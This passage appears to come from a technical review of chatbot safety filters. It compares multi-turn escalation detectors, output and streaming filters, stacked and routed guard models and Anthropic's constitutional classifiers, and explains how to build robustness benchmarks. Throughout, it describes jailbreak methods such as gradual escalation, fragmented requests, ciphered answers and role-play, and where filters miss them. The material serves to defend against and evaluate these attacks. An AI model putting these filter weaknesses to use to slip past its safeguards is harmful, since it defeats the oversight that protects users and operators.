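The harmful and harmless sessions in the test set came from different collections, so any consistent difference between them, such as subject matter or the length of the chatbot's answers, could help a detector tell them apart. CRA-Net couldn't have learned those differences from this test set, but they could still happen to help it, because its inputs include answer length and the number of new names.

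The weighted sum's AUROC of 0.063 is evidence of such a difference. It means that the sum ranked nearly all the harmless chats as more dangerous than nearly all the attacks. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.937, higher than either version of CRA-Net, but it would also treat low drift and few disclosures as signs of danger, which makes no sense for detecting harm. A detector can therefore do very well on this test by identifying where a conversation came from.

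The researchers had also removed ShareGPT chats that contained unsafe keywords. This left out many of the harmless conversations most likely to cause false alarms, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses.

The test also doesn't show that reading the whole conversation helped Qwen3Guard. The researchers didn't run the filter on each turn separately, so it may have caught many of the attacks from the last message alone.

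A high AUROC also didn't lead to a usable threshold. At the threshold chosen on generated sessions, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. The researchers report that Qwen3Guard has a false-positive rate of 100% when it catches 90% of attacks. That figure can't be right, because an AUROC of 0.997 allows a false-positive rate of at most about 6% at that point. Perhaps their program mishandled sessions with tied scores.

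#### What follows if the general model is best

If the ranking holds up in a fairer test, an operator whose conversations are mostly short could give an existing guard model the whole transcript and skip the special detector. The remaining reasons to use a running score would be speed, privacy and a record of which signal triggered the alarm.

The speed advantage is smaller than CRA-Net's size suggests. The network itself takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but calculating its three main signals took 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3-1B processed the whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. At 128 turns, the signals took 1.7 seconds per turn because the program recalculated them from the start of the conversation each time. A more efficient program could avoid most of that recalculation.

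The choice of guard model matters at least as much as the design. Llama Guard 3-1B scored 0.996 on the reworded generated sessions but only 0.695 on CoSafe and ShareGPT. In *Lattice*, Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in the larger Llama Guard 3-8B. It caught only half of the harmful conversations among 652 from a public dataset about social behaviour, although 98% of its alarms were correct.

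The paper's own system has GPT-4o-mini check conversations against six written rules, which it drafted and revised automatically using 100 labelled conversations. The system caught 93% of the harmful conversations, and 90% of the conversations it flagged were harmful. Llama Guard's general harm categories probably fit this dataset less well than rules written for it, so part of the gap between the two systems may come from their different rules rather than their ability to follow a conversation.

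A conversation with three user turns is also very short. Qwen3Guard did much worse on the longest texts in *LongGuard*, so its near-perfect score on CoSafe and ShareGPT is weak evidence of how it would perform in a conversation that lasts several hours.

### When a shorter window works better

More context doesn't always help. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector called GradSafe, which uses the chatbot's internal calculations rather than a separate guard model. GradSafe adds a compliant opening, "Sure", after the user's text. It then calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that opening more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters, so the score is

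score = cos(gradient for this text, average gradient for known harmful requests)

The researchers applied this to windows of consecutive user turns and used the highest score as the conversation's score. The detector never received the chatbot's answers. It runs before the chatbot responds and needs access to the model's parameters.

Using windows of three turns, the filter distinguished 537 human-written attack conversations from 183 harmless ones generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 when the generated conversations were replaced with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, matched to the attacks in length. The threshold chosen on the generated conversations flagged 9% of the harmless ones in that set but 91% of the WildChat conversations.

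Some of those alarms may have been correct, because a manual check found jailbreak templates in some WildChat conversations. The researchers kept these conversations in the harmless set because real traffic also contains such templates. Still, the generated conversations were mostly two turns long, neatly written and about subjects such as cooking and travel, so they did not represent real users' conversations well.

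The table shows the AUROC for different windows, all measured against the WildChat conversations. The automated attacks are 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, a method that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates.

| User turns scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Automated attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
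| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, single turns gave the best results for both kinds of attack. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution by harmless turns, whose contributions pull the gradient away from the direction typical of harmful requests.

A simplified example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose one turn produces a gradient exactly in the harmful direction, and each harmless turn adds a component of the same length at right angles to all the others. With *W* turns in the window, the score is 1/√W, so it falls from 1 for one turn to 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.38 for seven. Real gradients don't combine this neatly, but the score would fall for the same reason.

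Short windows can outperform longer ones only if some individual turn reveals the attack. Many of the human-written attacks seem to have such a turn, and 146 of the 537 are classified as direct requests. So not all of them fit the definition of accumulated risk, in which every turn passes when checked alone. The Crescendo attacks come closer to that definition. On these, checking single turns was no better than chance, and longer windows ranked the attacks below ordinary conversations.

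The researchers' review of the Crescendo conversations suggests that the detector did poorly because it didn't receive the chatbot's answers, where the harmful material usually appeared. The user's messages were formal and neutral. Llama Guard 3 8B, which also received only the user's side, did even worse on the same attacks, with an AUROC of 0.14 to 0.19. A filter for gradual escalation probably needs both sides of the conversation, even if it can then act only after the chatbot has written an answer.

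The results for Qwen2.5 were close to chance at every length, and scoring all the turns together worked best. Dilution can't explain these results. The harmful direction may be too weak in this model for GradSafe to use, so an operator would have to retest the method and choose a new window and threshold for every model.

### Training on the first offending answer

Developers training a conversation filter must decide which turns to label as unsafe. CRA-Net's training gives every turn the session's label but weights later turns more heavily. Harmful sessions often start harmlessly, so many of these labels are misleading.

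*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead locates the first offending answer. It studies AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. A simulated user pressured ten chatbots to behave in one of 13 harmful ways, such as encouraging self-harm or manipulating the user. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each conversation and cited the offending answers. The share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. In 84% of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, the first answer was still acceptable.

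The researchers made up to two training examples from each unsafe conversation. They cut the conversation off after the first unsafe answer and labelled that version "unsafe", then cut it off one answer earlier and labelled that version "safe". If the conversation's first answer was unsafe, there was no safe example.

Suppose a companion chatbot comforts a lonely user for three turns and then orders her to stop seeing her friends. The first three turns form the safe example, and all four form the unsafe one. The examples differ only in the fourth turn, so the filter has to learn from that turn.

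The researchers trained Llama Guard 3 8B on 16,846 of these examples and tested it on 857 others. Its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 77%, while the original model, given the same written policy, scored 26%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, prompted to act as filters, scored slightly higher, at 78% and 79%, but the trained model was better at identifying the kind of harm.

Cutting training conversations off at the first offence mainly reduced false alarms. A version trained on the same number of examples from complete conversations had a similar F1 but a false-positive rate of 45.9%, compared with 27.1% for the version trained on shortened ones. Even 27.1% would be far too high for a real service, but the test is unusually hard because every safe example comes from a conversation that is about to become unsafe. Ordinary conversations should be easier, but this training set contains none.

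Performance was weaker on real companion chats. The trained model's F1 was 42% on one collection and 59% on another, up from 27% and 30% for the original model with the same policy. Claude produced both the training and test labels, so the trained model could score well partly by learning Claude's mistakes. However, Claude's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample of 390 conversations.

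This method suits conversations in which the chatbot eventually gives a clearly unacceptable answer, but not fragmentation, where every answer may be acceptable and only the combination is harmful. A judge could mark the turn that completes the harmful combination, but Liao and colleagues didn't test such cases. The filter is also trained to treat everything before the offending turn as safe, so it isn't designed to warn the operator that a conversation is heading towards harm.

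### Training on several versions of one case

A filter may recognise harm in a single message but miss it in a conversation only because the format is unfamiliar. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training on several versions, or views, of the same case. For example, an attempt to obtain a customer's private data can appear as a direct request, a chatbot's answer, a multi-turn conversation, or a log of actions by one AI agent or by several working together.

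The researchers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model write the conversations and agent logs. They then trained Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B with three objectives:

- The classification objective rewards the correct label for each view.
- The contrastive objective makes the model's internal representations of two views more similar if they come from the same case and have the same label, and less similar otherwise.
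- The calibration objective compares the model's confidence in its verdict on one view with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others.

If the model is 95% confident about the conversation but gives the correct label an average probability of 60% in the other views, training lowers its confidence. Training penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence because an operator can send uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

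The trained model's F1 was an average of 45 percentage points higher than the original Qwen3Guard's on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank by 35 points. The new training lowered F1 on ordinary prompts and answers by only 0.35 points on average.

The original model is a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, like the one that scored 0.997 on the CoSafe and ShareGPT sessions. Yet its F1 on two of the new benchmarks was at most 43% and 39%, given the gains of 57 and 61 points there. A guard model that does well on chat transcripts may therefore do poorly on an agent's logs or under a custom policy.

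The benchmarks that show these gains test filters on agent logs and custom policies, not on chats that escalate gradually. The training cases also come from prompts and answers that already had a safety label, so in most of them the harm probably fits in a single message. Rewriting these cases as conversations teaches the filter to recognise familiar harm in a longer format, but not necessarily harm that arises only when several acceptable turns are combined.

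## Checking the answer and combining filters

A user can hide a request in cipher or veiled language, but the chatbot will usually answer in ordinary prose, because the user needs to be able to read it. The output filter therefore often classifies plainer text than the input filter does. It can also catch harm that wasn't in the request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticides whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making a toxic chemical.

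Answers may also be easier to label than requests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that datasets disagree more about which requests are harmful than about which answers are. This is probably because some datasets allow a borderline request on the assumption that the chatbot will answer it safely, while others count it as harmful whatever the answer.

### What an output filter misses

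An output filter loses its advantage if the answer is disguised too. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could get a chatbot to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, or to write in metaphors. A filter can often recognise a standard encoding from the answer alone, but identifying what a substituted word stands for requires the user's message. Such disguises also make the chatbot less capable. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

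Other answers, such as "Yes, that should work," are dangerous only after certain questions. When a user splits a prohibited request into small parts, every answer may be acceptable even when the filter checks it together with its question, so the filter also needs information from earlier turns.

A filter that waits for the complete answer can also act too late. If the application displays text as the model generates it, the user has already read the answer by the time the filter checks it. The delay can be worse with an AI agent, because the agent may have already acted.

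Even a filter that flags an answer in time depends on the surrounding software to cut the answer off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Anthropic's first test of its filters, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. As a result, one tester seemed to have defeated the system completely.

### Checking an answer while the model generates it

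An operator can check an answer after every token or sentence so that the user doesn't have to wait for the complete answer. Both methods introduce new errors, because the filter can stop an answer that would have remained safe or stop a harmful one too late.

HaloGuard 2.0, a filter with 0.8 billion parameters, estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe after every token. It stops the answer if this probability is at least 0.975 at one token or at least 0.70 at two consecutive tokens. The first condition lets it stop very short harmful answers, and the second catches more gradual changes. On one H100 graphics processor handling 64 answers at once, the check takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer.

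To learn when to stop an answer, the filter needs training examples labelled with the point where the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues label every token before that point safe and every later one unsafe. Anthropic's 2025 filter was instead trained to predict from each partial answer whether the complete one would be harmful. A harmless opening can therefore get a high score because harmful text often follows it. The 2026 probe avoids much of this problem because its training gives most weight to the tokens that look most harmful. It also averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token is less likely to stop an answer.

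*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer after each sentence. A buffer holds back each sentence until the filter has approved it, while the model continues with the next. The user waits for the first sentence but should notice little delay after that. Across five benchmarks, the filter caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point.

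Checking so often gives a filter many chances to raise a false alarm. The table shows how other filters performed on Yu and colleagues' test set, which includes the reasoning a model generates before its answer.

| Filter | F1 on complete answers | Safe answers flagged at some point when checked by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompted to classify | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 95.4% | 45.2% |
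| Qwen3Guard 8B | 95.3% | 45.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 91.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.0% | 27.1% |

A guard model that does very well on complete answers can be unusable on partial ones. GPT-5.5 raised few false alarms but caught only 31% of the unsafe answers within two sentences.

These detection figures count sentences from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins, so a filter could score well by reacting to the question and flagging the answer almost immediately.

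### Reading the answer with its question

Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with matched pairs, each containing one prompt with a safe answer and an unsafe answer. A filter that relies only on the prompt gives both answers the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0, trained on 478,532 answers, classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. About 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well in training without using the rest of the answer.

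An output filter like this is almost a second input filter, so it will tend to miss disguised requests and will stop safe answers to alarming questions.

The researchers then trained a copy of the filter on 106,043 more answers in matched pairs, with both answers in each pair from the same model. About half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. Averaging the weights of the copy and the original raised the average F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6% and cut false positives by 38%. An earlier attempt showed that the pairing mattered. The researchers had relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without including matched unsafe ones, and the share of harm the filter caught fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had started to treat whole topics as safe.

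The gain may be smaller on unfamiliar data, because the researchers designed the new training answers partly by studying the filter's errors on the same six benchmarks. The final version still missed 30% of the harmful answers in one of them, WildGuardTest.

A filter still needs to read the question when the answer is in code. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the prompt alone, then checks it together with the answer as the answer is written. This also helps when a user scatters a request through a long text, because the chatbot often reassembles the pieces as it begins to answer. Testers found four attacks that beat Anthropic's separate input and output filters on all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one such attack against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run. Reading the prompt also exposes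 a filter to any documents in it, and in She and colleagues' test these documents changed 5–15% of the output verdicts.

### Before the model, after it, or both

Hu and colleagues compared filter positions on 1,250 single-turn English conversations. Annotators wrote the prompts and labelled the prompts and answers for harm. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered, and Azure AI Content Safety was the filter at every position. All figures in the table are shares of the 1,250 turns.

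| Arrangement | Blocked | Harmful answer shown | Harmless prompt blocked | Useful answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 3.68% | 0% | 94.00% |
| Input filter | 49.76% | 1.28% | 3.28% | 47.84% |
| Output filter | 9.60% | 2.40% | 2.08% | 85.68% |
| Both filters | 52.08% | 0.96% | 5.20% | 45.84% |
| Output filter with rewriting | 0.24% | 2.40% | 0% | 95.04% |

The block rates are high because 618 of the prompts were harmful. The models gave harmful answers to only 37 of those, and to nine of the harmless prompts. The input filter blocked 622 turns and prevented 30 harmful answers, while the output filter blocked 120 and prevented 16. Adding the output filter to the input filter blocked 29 more turns and prevented four more harmful answers.

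The last column makes the input filter look worse than it is. A refusal by the chatbot counts as useful if it addresses the request, but a standard block message doesn't count, even when the request was harmful. The column for harmless prompts is a fairer measure of how much the filters hinder legitimate users. The output filter also does better in that column, though by much less.

An operator that can tolerate harmful answers on at most 1% of turns like these has to use both filters. If it can tolerate 2.4%, it can use the output filter alone and block far fewer people.

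Real traffic contains much less harm, so the differences are smaller. The researchers replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of a Microsoft product's traffic. Using only the output filter instead of both lowered the block rate from 0.149% to 0.114%. That meant about 52 fewer blocked turns and about two more harmful answers let through. Automatic graders did the labeling because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations.

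These results apply to isolated questions put to well-trained chatbots. They don't show which position works best when a user builds up a request over many turns, or when the chatbot's model is easier to manipulate.

#### Rewriting instead of blocking

The rewriting system replaces flagged answers instead of blocking them immediately. A small classifier decides whether the user should get a refusal or a safer version of the answer, and another language model writes it. The output filter then checks the new text and blocks it if it is still unacceptable. The classifier chose refusals for 83 of the 120 flagged answers and safer versions for the other 37. The filter passed 117 of the new texts, and human reviewers labelled all of them safe and relevant.

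Rewriting left the number of harmful answers shown at 30, because the filter had not flagged those answers and the system therefore did not change them. Rewriting mainly helps people whom the filter would otherwise have blocked.

Rewriting can also remove useful material. In a review of 109 outputs, some rewritten texts related to self-harm had lost the crisis resources in the original. In another case, the system replaced a detailed rebuttal of a prejudice against Hindus with a shorter refusal. The measure of usefulness counted both responses as useful.

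The additional delay depends on the design. Choosing and writing the new text took an average of 0.47 seconds when probes made the choice and 13.8 seconds when a large language model made it. Neither figure includes the time taken by the filter checks.

### How the errors of two filters combine

Suppose an input filter misses 20% of harmful cases, an output filter misses 15%, and the system blocks a turn if either filter flags it. A harmful case gets through only if both filters miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases. If the errors overlap completely, the output filter misses only cases that the input filter also missed, so 15% get through, the same as with the output filter alone.

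Combining filters can also block more harmless turns. If two filters each have a 1% false-positive rate and their false alarms are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of harmless turns. If the false alarms overlap completely, the combined rate stays at 1%. Overlap therefore means fewer false alarms for legitimate users, but it also means the filters catch less harm together.

Real filters usually fall between these extremes. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the filters' misses, then

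share missed by both = m₁m₂ + φ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

With miss rates of 20% and 15%, a correlation of just 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 3% to 7.3%.

Hu and colleagues' counts give a rough check on whether the two filters fail independently. Of the 46 harmful answers, the output filter passed 30, and the input filter passed the prompts that led to 16. About 10 harmful answers would get past both filters if the two outcomes were independent, and 16 would with the largest possible overlap. The actual number was 12. The input filter blocked 41 of the 632 harmless prompts, the output filter blocked turns for 26, and together they blocked 65, almost exactly the number expected if the false alarms were independent.

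The overlap was larger in the researchers' second test, which used public ToxicChat prompts, a different filter and automatic labels. Eleven harmful answers got past both filters, compared with seven or eight expected if the filters' errors were independent. Both filters blocked 21 of the turns with harmless prompts, compared with about two expected by chance. Each test used the same filter at both positions, so even the same software can make fairly different errors when it receives different texts. There were too few harmful answers for a precise estimate.

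#### Why shared training data makes errors overlap

Two filters trained on the same examples tend to have the same gaps. Suppose the filters still miss 20% and 15% of harmful messages overall, but 10% of harmful messages are in a script missing from both training sets, and both filters miss all of these. If their errors on the other 90% are independent, the combined miss rate is 10.6%, compared with 3% if all their errors were independent. The individual miss rates are the same in both cases, so they can't reveal the overlap.

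Shared labels have a similar effect. If the same language model labelled both training sets, both filters can learn its mistakes. This risk applies to publicly available guard models. Bassani and Sanchez found that most of them were trained on datasets derived from a single collection of conversations.

Two filters whose errors look independent on ordinary test items can still fail together under attack. An attacker who can try repeatedly will look for the few messages that both filters miss, and needs only one. An operator therefore has to attack the complete system to find out how robust it is, rather than just multiply the filters' separate miss rates.

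### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* are language models trained on synthetic examples. Another model generates the examples, guided by a constitution, which is a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. The input filter checks the prompt, and the output filter checks the answer at every token. The input filter also learns to block attempts to set up a code that would hide the answer from the output filter, so each covers some of the other's weaknesses.

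Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype designed to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none of their reports showed it answering all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In a sample of their queries, about 14% succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone, 2% with an input filter added, and 0.5% with an output filter as well. However, the prototype refused about 44% of real traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

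An improved version, tested on chemical weapons alone, reduced the success rate of new automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. Compared with the unguarded model, it raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. The same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% with the broader constitution, which covered all four kinds of weapon.

The successor uses a cascade in which a linear probe on the chatbot's activations screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious breach if, on more than five target questions, it obtained at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

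| Design | Computing cost relative to separate filters | Serious breaches per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1% to computation. It also reports that the system cut the refusal rate by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the separate filters in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the change of design probably explains only a small part of that drop. The two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates than the final one.

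The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, that many attempts would produce 1.7 breaches on average, so finding one is unsurprising even if the new system is no more robust. No tester found an attack that worked on all the target questions. Testers of the previous design in Anthropic's bounty programme hadn't found one either, but experts outside the programme later found such attacks with considerable effort and automated tools.

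Tests of the final design suggest that filters' errors can overlap less when the filters use different inputs. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less strongly correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. All of them had learned from the same kind of data, so the probe's advantage probably comes from using the chatbot's activations instead of the text. The researchers chose the score weights using the same test data, which may exaggerate the gain, although equal weights worked almost as well.

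### Specialised filters behind a router

Filters can also divide the work by type of harm. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that a single model struggles to learn the different rules for harms such as hate speech and an agent deleting emails without permission. Their system, RouteGuard, has five small specialist filters covering agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router sends each conversation to one or more of these filters, or to none if the conversation seems harmless. The system reports every type of harm they find.

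The table compares RouteGuard with two single guard models that the researchers trained on the same data. They tested all three on GuardZoo, a benchmark published with RouteGuard, using data from familiar and unfamiliar sources.

| System | F1 for detecting harm, familiar → unfamiliar | F1 for naming the type of harm, familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5% → 66.1% | 70.4% → 46.4% |
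| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3% → 36.9% | 71.8% → 23.1% |
| RouteGuard with an 8B router | 91.5% → 66.3% | 72.2% → 53.0% |

Specialisation helped the system classify the type of harm in unfamiliar data, but the system was hardly better at detecting harm than the stronger single model. Classifying the type can still matter if an operator sends self-harm and cybercrime cases to different teams.

The router is also a weak point, because no specialist checks a harmful conversation that the router treats as harmless. Suppose the router wrongly passes 5% of harmful conversations and the specialists miss 10% of the ones they receive. The system misses 14.5% in total, more than either part alone. Input and output filters can serve as second opinions on each other, but the specialists do not. With a router of only 0.6 billion parameters, RouteGuard correctly classified 86.3% of familiar conversations as safe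 or unsafe, compared with 87.4% for a single guard model of that size.

The division makes the system easier to extend. To cover a new type of harm, a developer can train another specialist, leave the existing ones unchanged, and update the router with a sample of the full dataset. When Mo and colleagues added the five areas one at a time, the divided system retained more of its ability to name types of harm than a single model retrained on each new area in turn.

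## How a robustness benchmark builds its test inputs

A robustness benchmark is a set of test inputs, each with a correct verdict. It measures how a filter's errors change when the form or context of a message changes. Its builders write a policy, collect plain harmful requests, and then produce altered versions and harmless counterparts of each. A mistake at any of these steps can make a filter look stronger or weaker than it is.

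### Fixing the policy and the system

A benchmark's builders need a written policy before they can label inputs as harmful or harmless. A plea for a late refund may break a retailer's rules, but a general-purpose guard model is unlikely to have a category for it. If the benchmark labels that plea harmful, it penalizes a guard model that follows its own policy and allows the plea.

The builders also have to specify whether they are testing an input filter, an output filter or the complete assistant, and which version, threshold and prompt template they are using. The template alone can change the result a great deal. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran five guard models with seven templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. With its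 developer's own template, ShieldGemma scored 63.2%, below its best result.

### Collecting seed cases

A seed case is a plain request that clearly breaks one rule of the policy. The filter should catch most seeds unaltered, because altering a request it already misses can't reveal any loss of robustness. Builders can take seeds from user traffic, write them, or reuse public datasets. User traffic is the most realistic source, but it contains few harmful requests and a lot of private information. Public datasets take the least work to obtain, but each follows its own policy, which may not match the filter's.

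Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo from 32,460 samples in nine datasets. Some datasets used different names for nearly the same harm, and others recorded only whether a sample was safe. The researchers merged overlapping categories into 19, then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

Merging makes the datasets comparable but discards distinctions that an operator may need. One of the 15 categories is "controversial topics and politics", which many operators would allow. Another covers AI agents that act without permission, which an ordinary content policy may not mention.

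Existing guard models did badly at naming GuardZoo's harm categories. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 70% for detecting harm but only 14% for naming its category. Training on GuardZoo raised the second score to 70%. The 14% therefore mostly reflects the model's unfamiliarity with the categories, not how much harm it misses.

The categories are also uneven in size. Among samples with a single type of harm, 2,259 involve hate speech or harassment and only 70 involve child abuse. The researchers set aside a fifth of the samples from most sources for testing, so the test set has at most about 14 of those 70. If a filter's verdict changed on one of them, the share it caught would move by at least 7 percentage points. Benchmark builders can avoid this by deciding how many seeds each category needs before they start collecting.

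### Turning one seed into a grid

Suppose the seed case is a plain request for help that the policy prohibits. The builders pair it with a benign request of the same length about something permitted in the same field. They write three versions of each request, one in plain wording, one with typos and one in translation. They then present each version in three ways (alone, with a harmless document, and spread over four turns), so one seed produces 18 test inputs.

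The table shows invented verdicts for one filter. Each cell gives the verdict on the harmful request, then the verdict on its twin.

| | Alone | With a harmless document | Over four turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | blocked / passed | passed / passed | blocked / passed |
| With typos | blocked / blocked | blocked / blocked | blocked / blocked |
| Translated | blocked / passed | passed / passed | passed / passed |

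The correct result is "blocked / passed" everywhere, meaning that the filter blocks the harmful request and passes its harmless twin. The document makes the filter miss the harmful request in plain wording and in translation. With typos, the filter blocks everything, including the harmless twins, as the Granite Guardian models tended to do with disguised words. A test without the twins would show a perfect result for typos.

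The filter catches the request when it is either translated or spread over four turns, but misses it when it is both. A benchmark that changes only one thing at a time would miss this failure. But testing every combination of 200 seeds, five wordings and four settings takes 8,000 inputs, counting both the harmful requests and their twins. A reasonable compromise is to test single changes on every seed and combinations on a sample.

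#### Keeping the harm constant

A variant is useful only if it is still as harmful as the seed. A typo can turn one word into another, and a translator can soften a request until it no longer breaks the policy. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their veiled requests by hand for this reason. A good check is to have someone who hasn't seen the seed judge whether the variant breaks the policy. The harmless twins need the same check, since altering them could make them ambiguous.

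User-supplied content can change the correct label for a request as well as the filter's verdict. A harmless encyclopedia passage should not change the label of a harmful request. When a user pastes in a threat, however, the correct label depends on what the user asks the chatbot to do with it, so the benchmark's builders have to pair the same document with both a legitimate task and a prohibited one.

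In a multi-turn version, the policy should allow each message on its own, but the messages together should still make the seed's full request. If a chatbot writes new answers for every test, two filters will receive different conversations. A saved transcript gives every filter the same conversation, but the test then can't show whether the operator's own chatbot would have given those answers. CRA-Bench, the set of generated conversations on which Mishra and colleagues trained and tested CRA-Net, consists of saved transcripts. Each one records the turn at which the attack begins, so a tester can measure how early a filter reacts.

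#### Why pairs reveal more than separate sets

Suppose a filter misses 20 of 100 plain requests and 20 of 100 requests that come with documents. If the two sets contain different requests, the documents seem to make no difference. If they contain the same requests, the tester might find that 12 got through only with a document and 12 only without one. The document would then change the result for 24 of the 100 requests, a flip rate of 24%, and an attacker who can choose whether to attach one would get 32 requests through.

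Separate sets can also make documents appear to weaken the filter when they don't. If the requests with documents happen to be subtler, the filter will miss more of them even if the documents have no influence on it. Pairing rules this out because both versions contain the same request.

### Matching the harmless conversations

A filter can score well without detecting harm if the harmful and harmless cases differ in some other consistent way. CoSafe, the source of Mishra and colleagues' human-written attacks, is an extreme example. In the 1,800 CoSafe conversations they used, all 750 gradually escalating attacks had three user turns, and all 1,050 conversations in the comparison group had one. A program that only counts turns separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000.

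The researchers' weighted sum of three signals scored 0.9999 on this set, while GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the full transcripts, scored 0.659. GPT-4o-mini probably scored lower because the comparison group included many direct attacks in a single message. A competent judge of harm would flag those attacks, so the test penalised the better detector of harm.

When the researchers compared the same 750 attacks with 132 harmless ShareGPT chats of three user turns each, the weighted sum's AUROC fell to 0.083, far below chance. No statistical correction could have fixed the original comparison, because its two groups had no conversation lengths in common.

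CRA-Bench has 600 harmful conversations and 600 benign twins on the same topics. Every conversation has eight user turns, so counting turns is no better than guessing for identifying the harmful ones. A later extension added two types of attack with closely matched twins. In the first, the user gets the chatbot to play a character and then asks for harmful content in that role, while the twin sets up the same character and asks for ordinary creative writing. In the second, the user places a harmful request among long harmless passages, and the twin has the same passages without the request.

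Twins of equal length can still differ in other ways. In CRA-Bench, the difference between famous and invented names was enough to distort the weighted sum. Builders can look for such differences by training a very simple classifier to tell the twins apart from features like message length, punctuation and the number of names. If it does much better than chance, the twins need revising.

#### What the templates cost

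CRA-Bench gets its close matching from templates, which also make the conversations repetitive. The first version has 9,600 user messages but only 1,197 distinct ones, and the most common appears 200 times. The reworded version has 3,359 distinct messages, and the most common appears 36 times. The repetition made the first version much easier for CRA-Net, whose score dropped after the rewording.

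Rewording a test conversation doesn't change its sequence of events. In two of the three original attack types, each step still comes at a fixed point in the conversation, whereas real users change the subject, forget what they asked and complain about the last answer. A benchmark built from templates can isolate the effect of one change, but its builders also need some human-written conversations to check that the results carry over, which Llama Guard 3-1B's results did not.

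### Labelling

The builders can reuse a seed's label for its variants once they have confirmed that the harm is unchanged, but the seed's label must be correct. Mo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku label every GuardZoo sample independently. They accepted a label if all three models agreed on both the verdict and the types of harm, which happened for 20,133 samples. Trained annotators labeled the other 12,327 (38%) using written definitions and examples.

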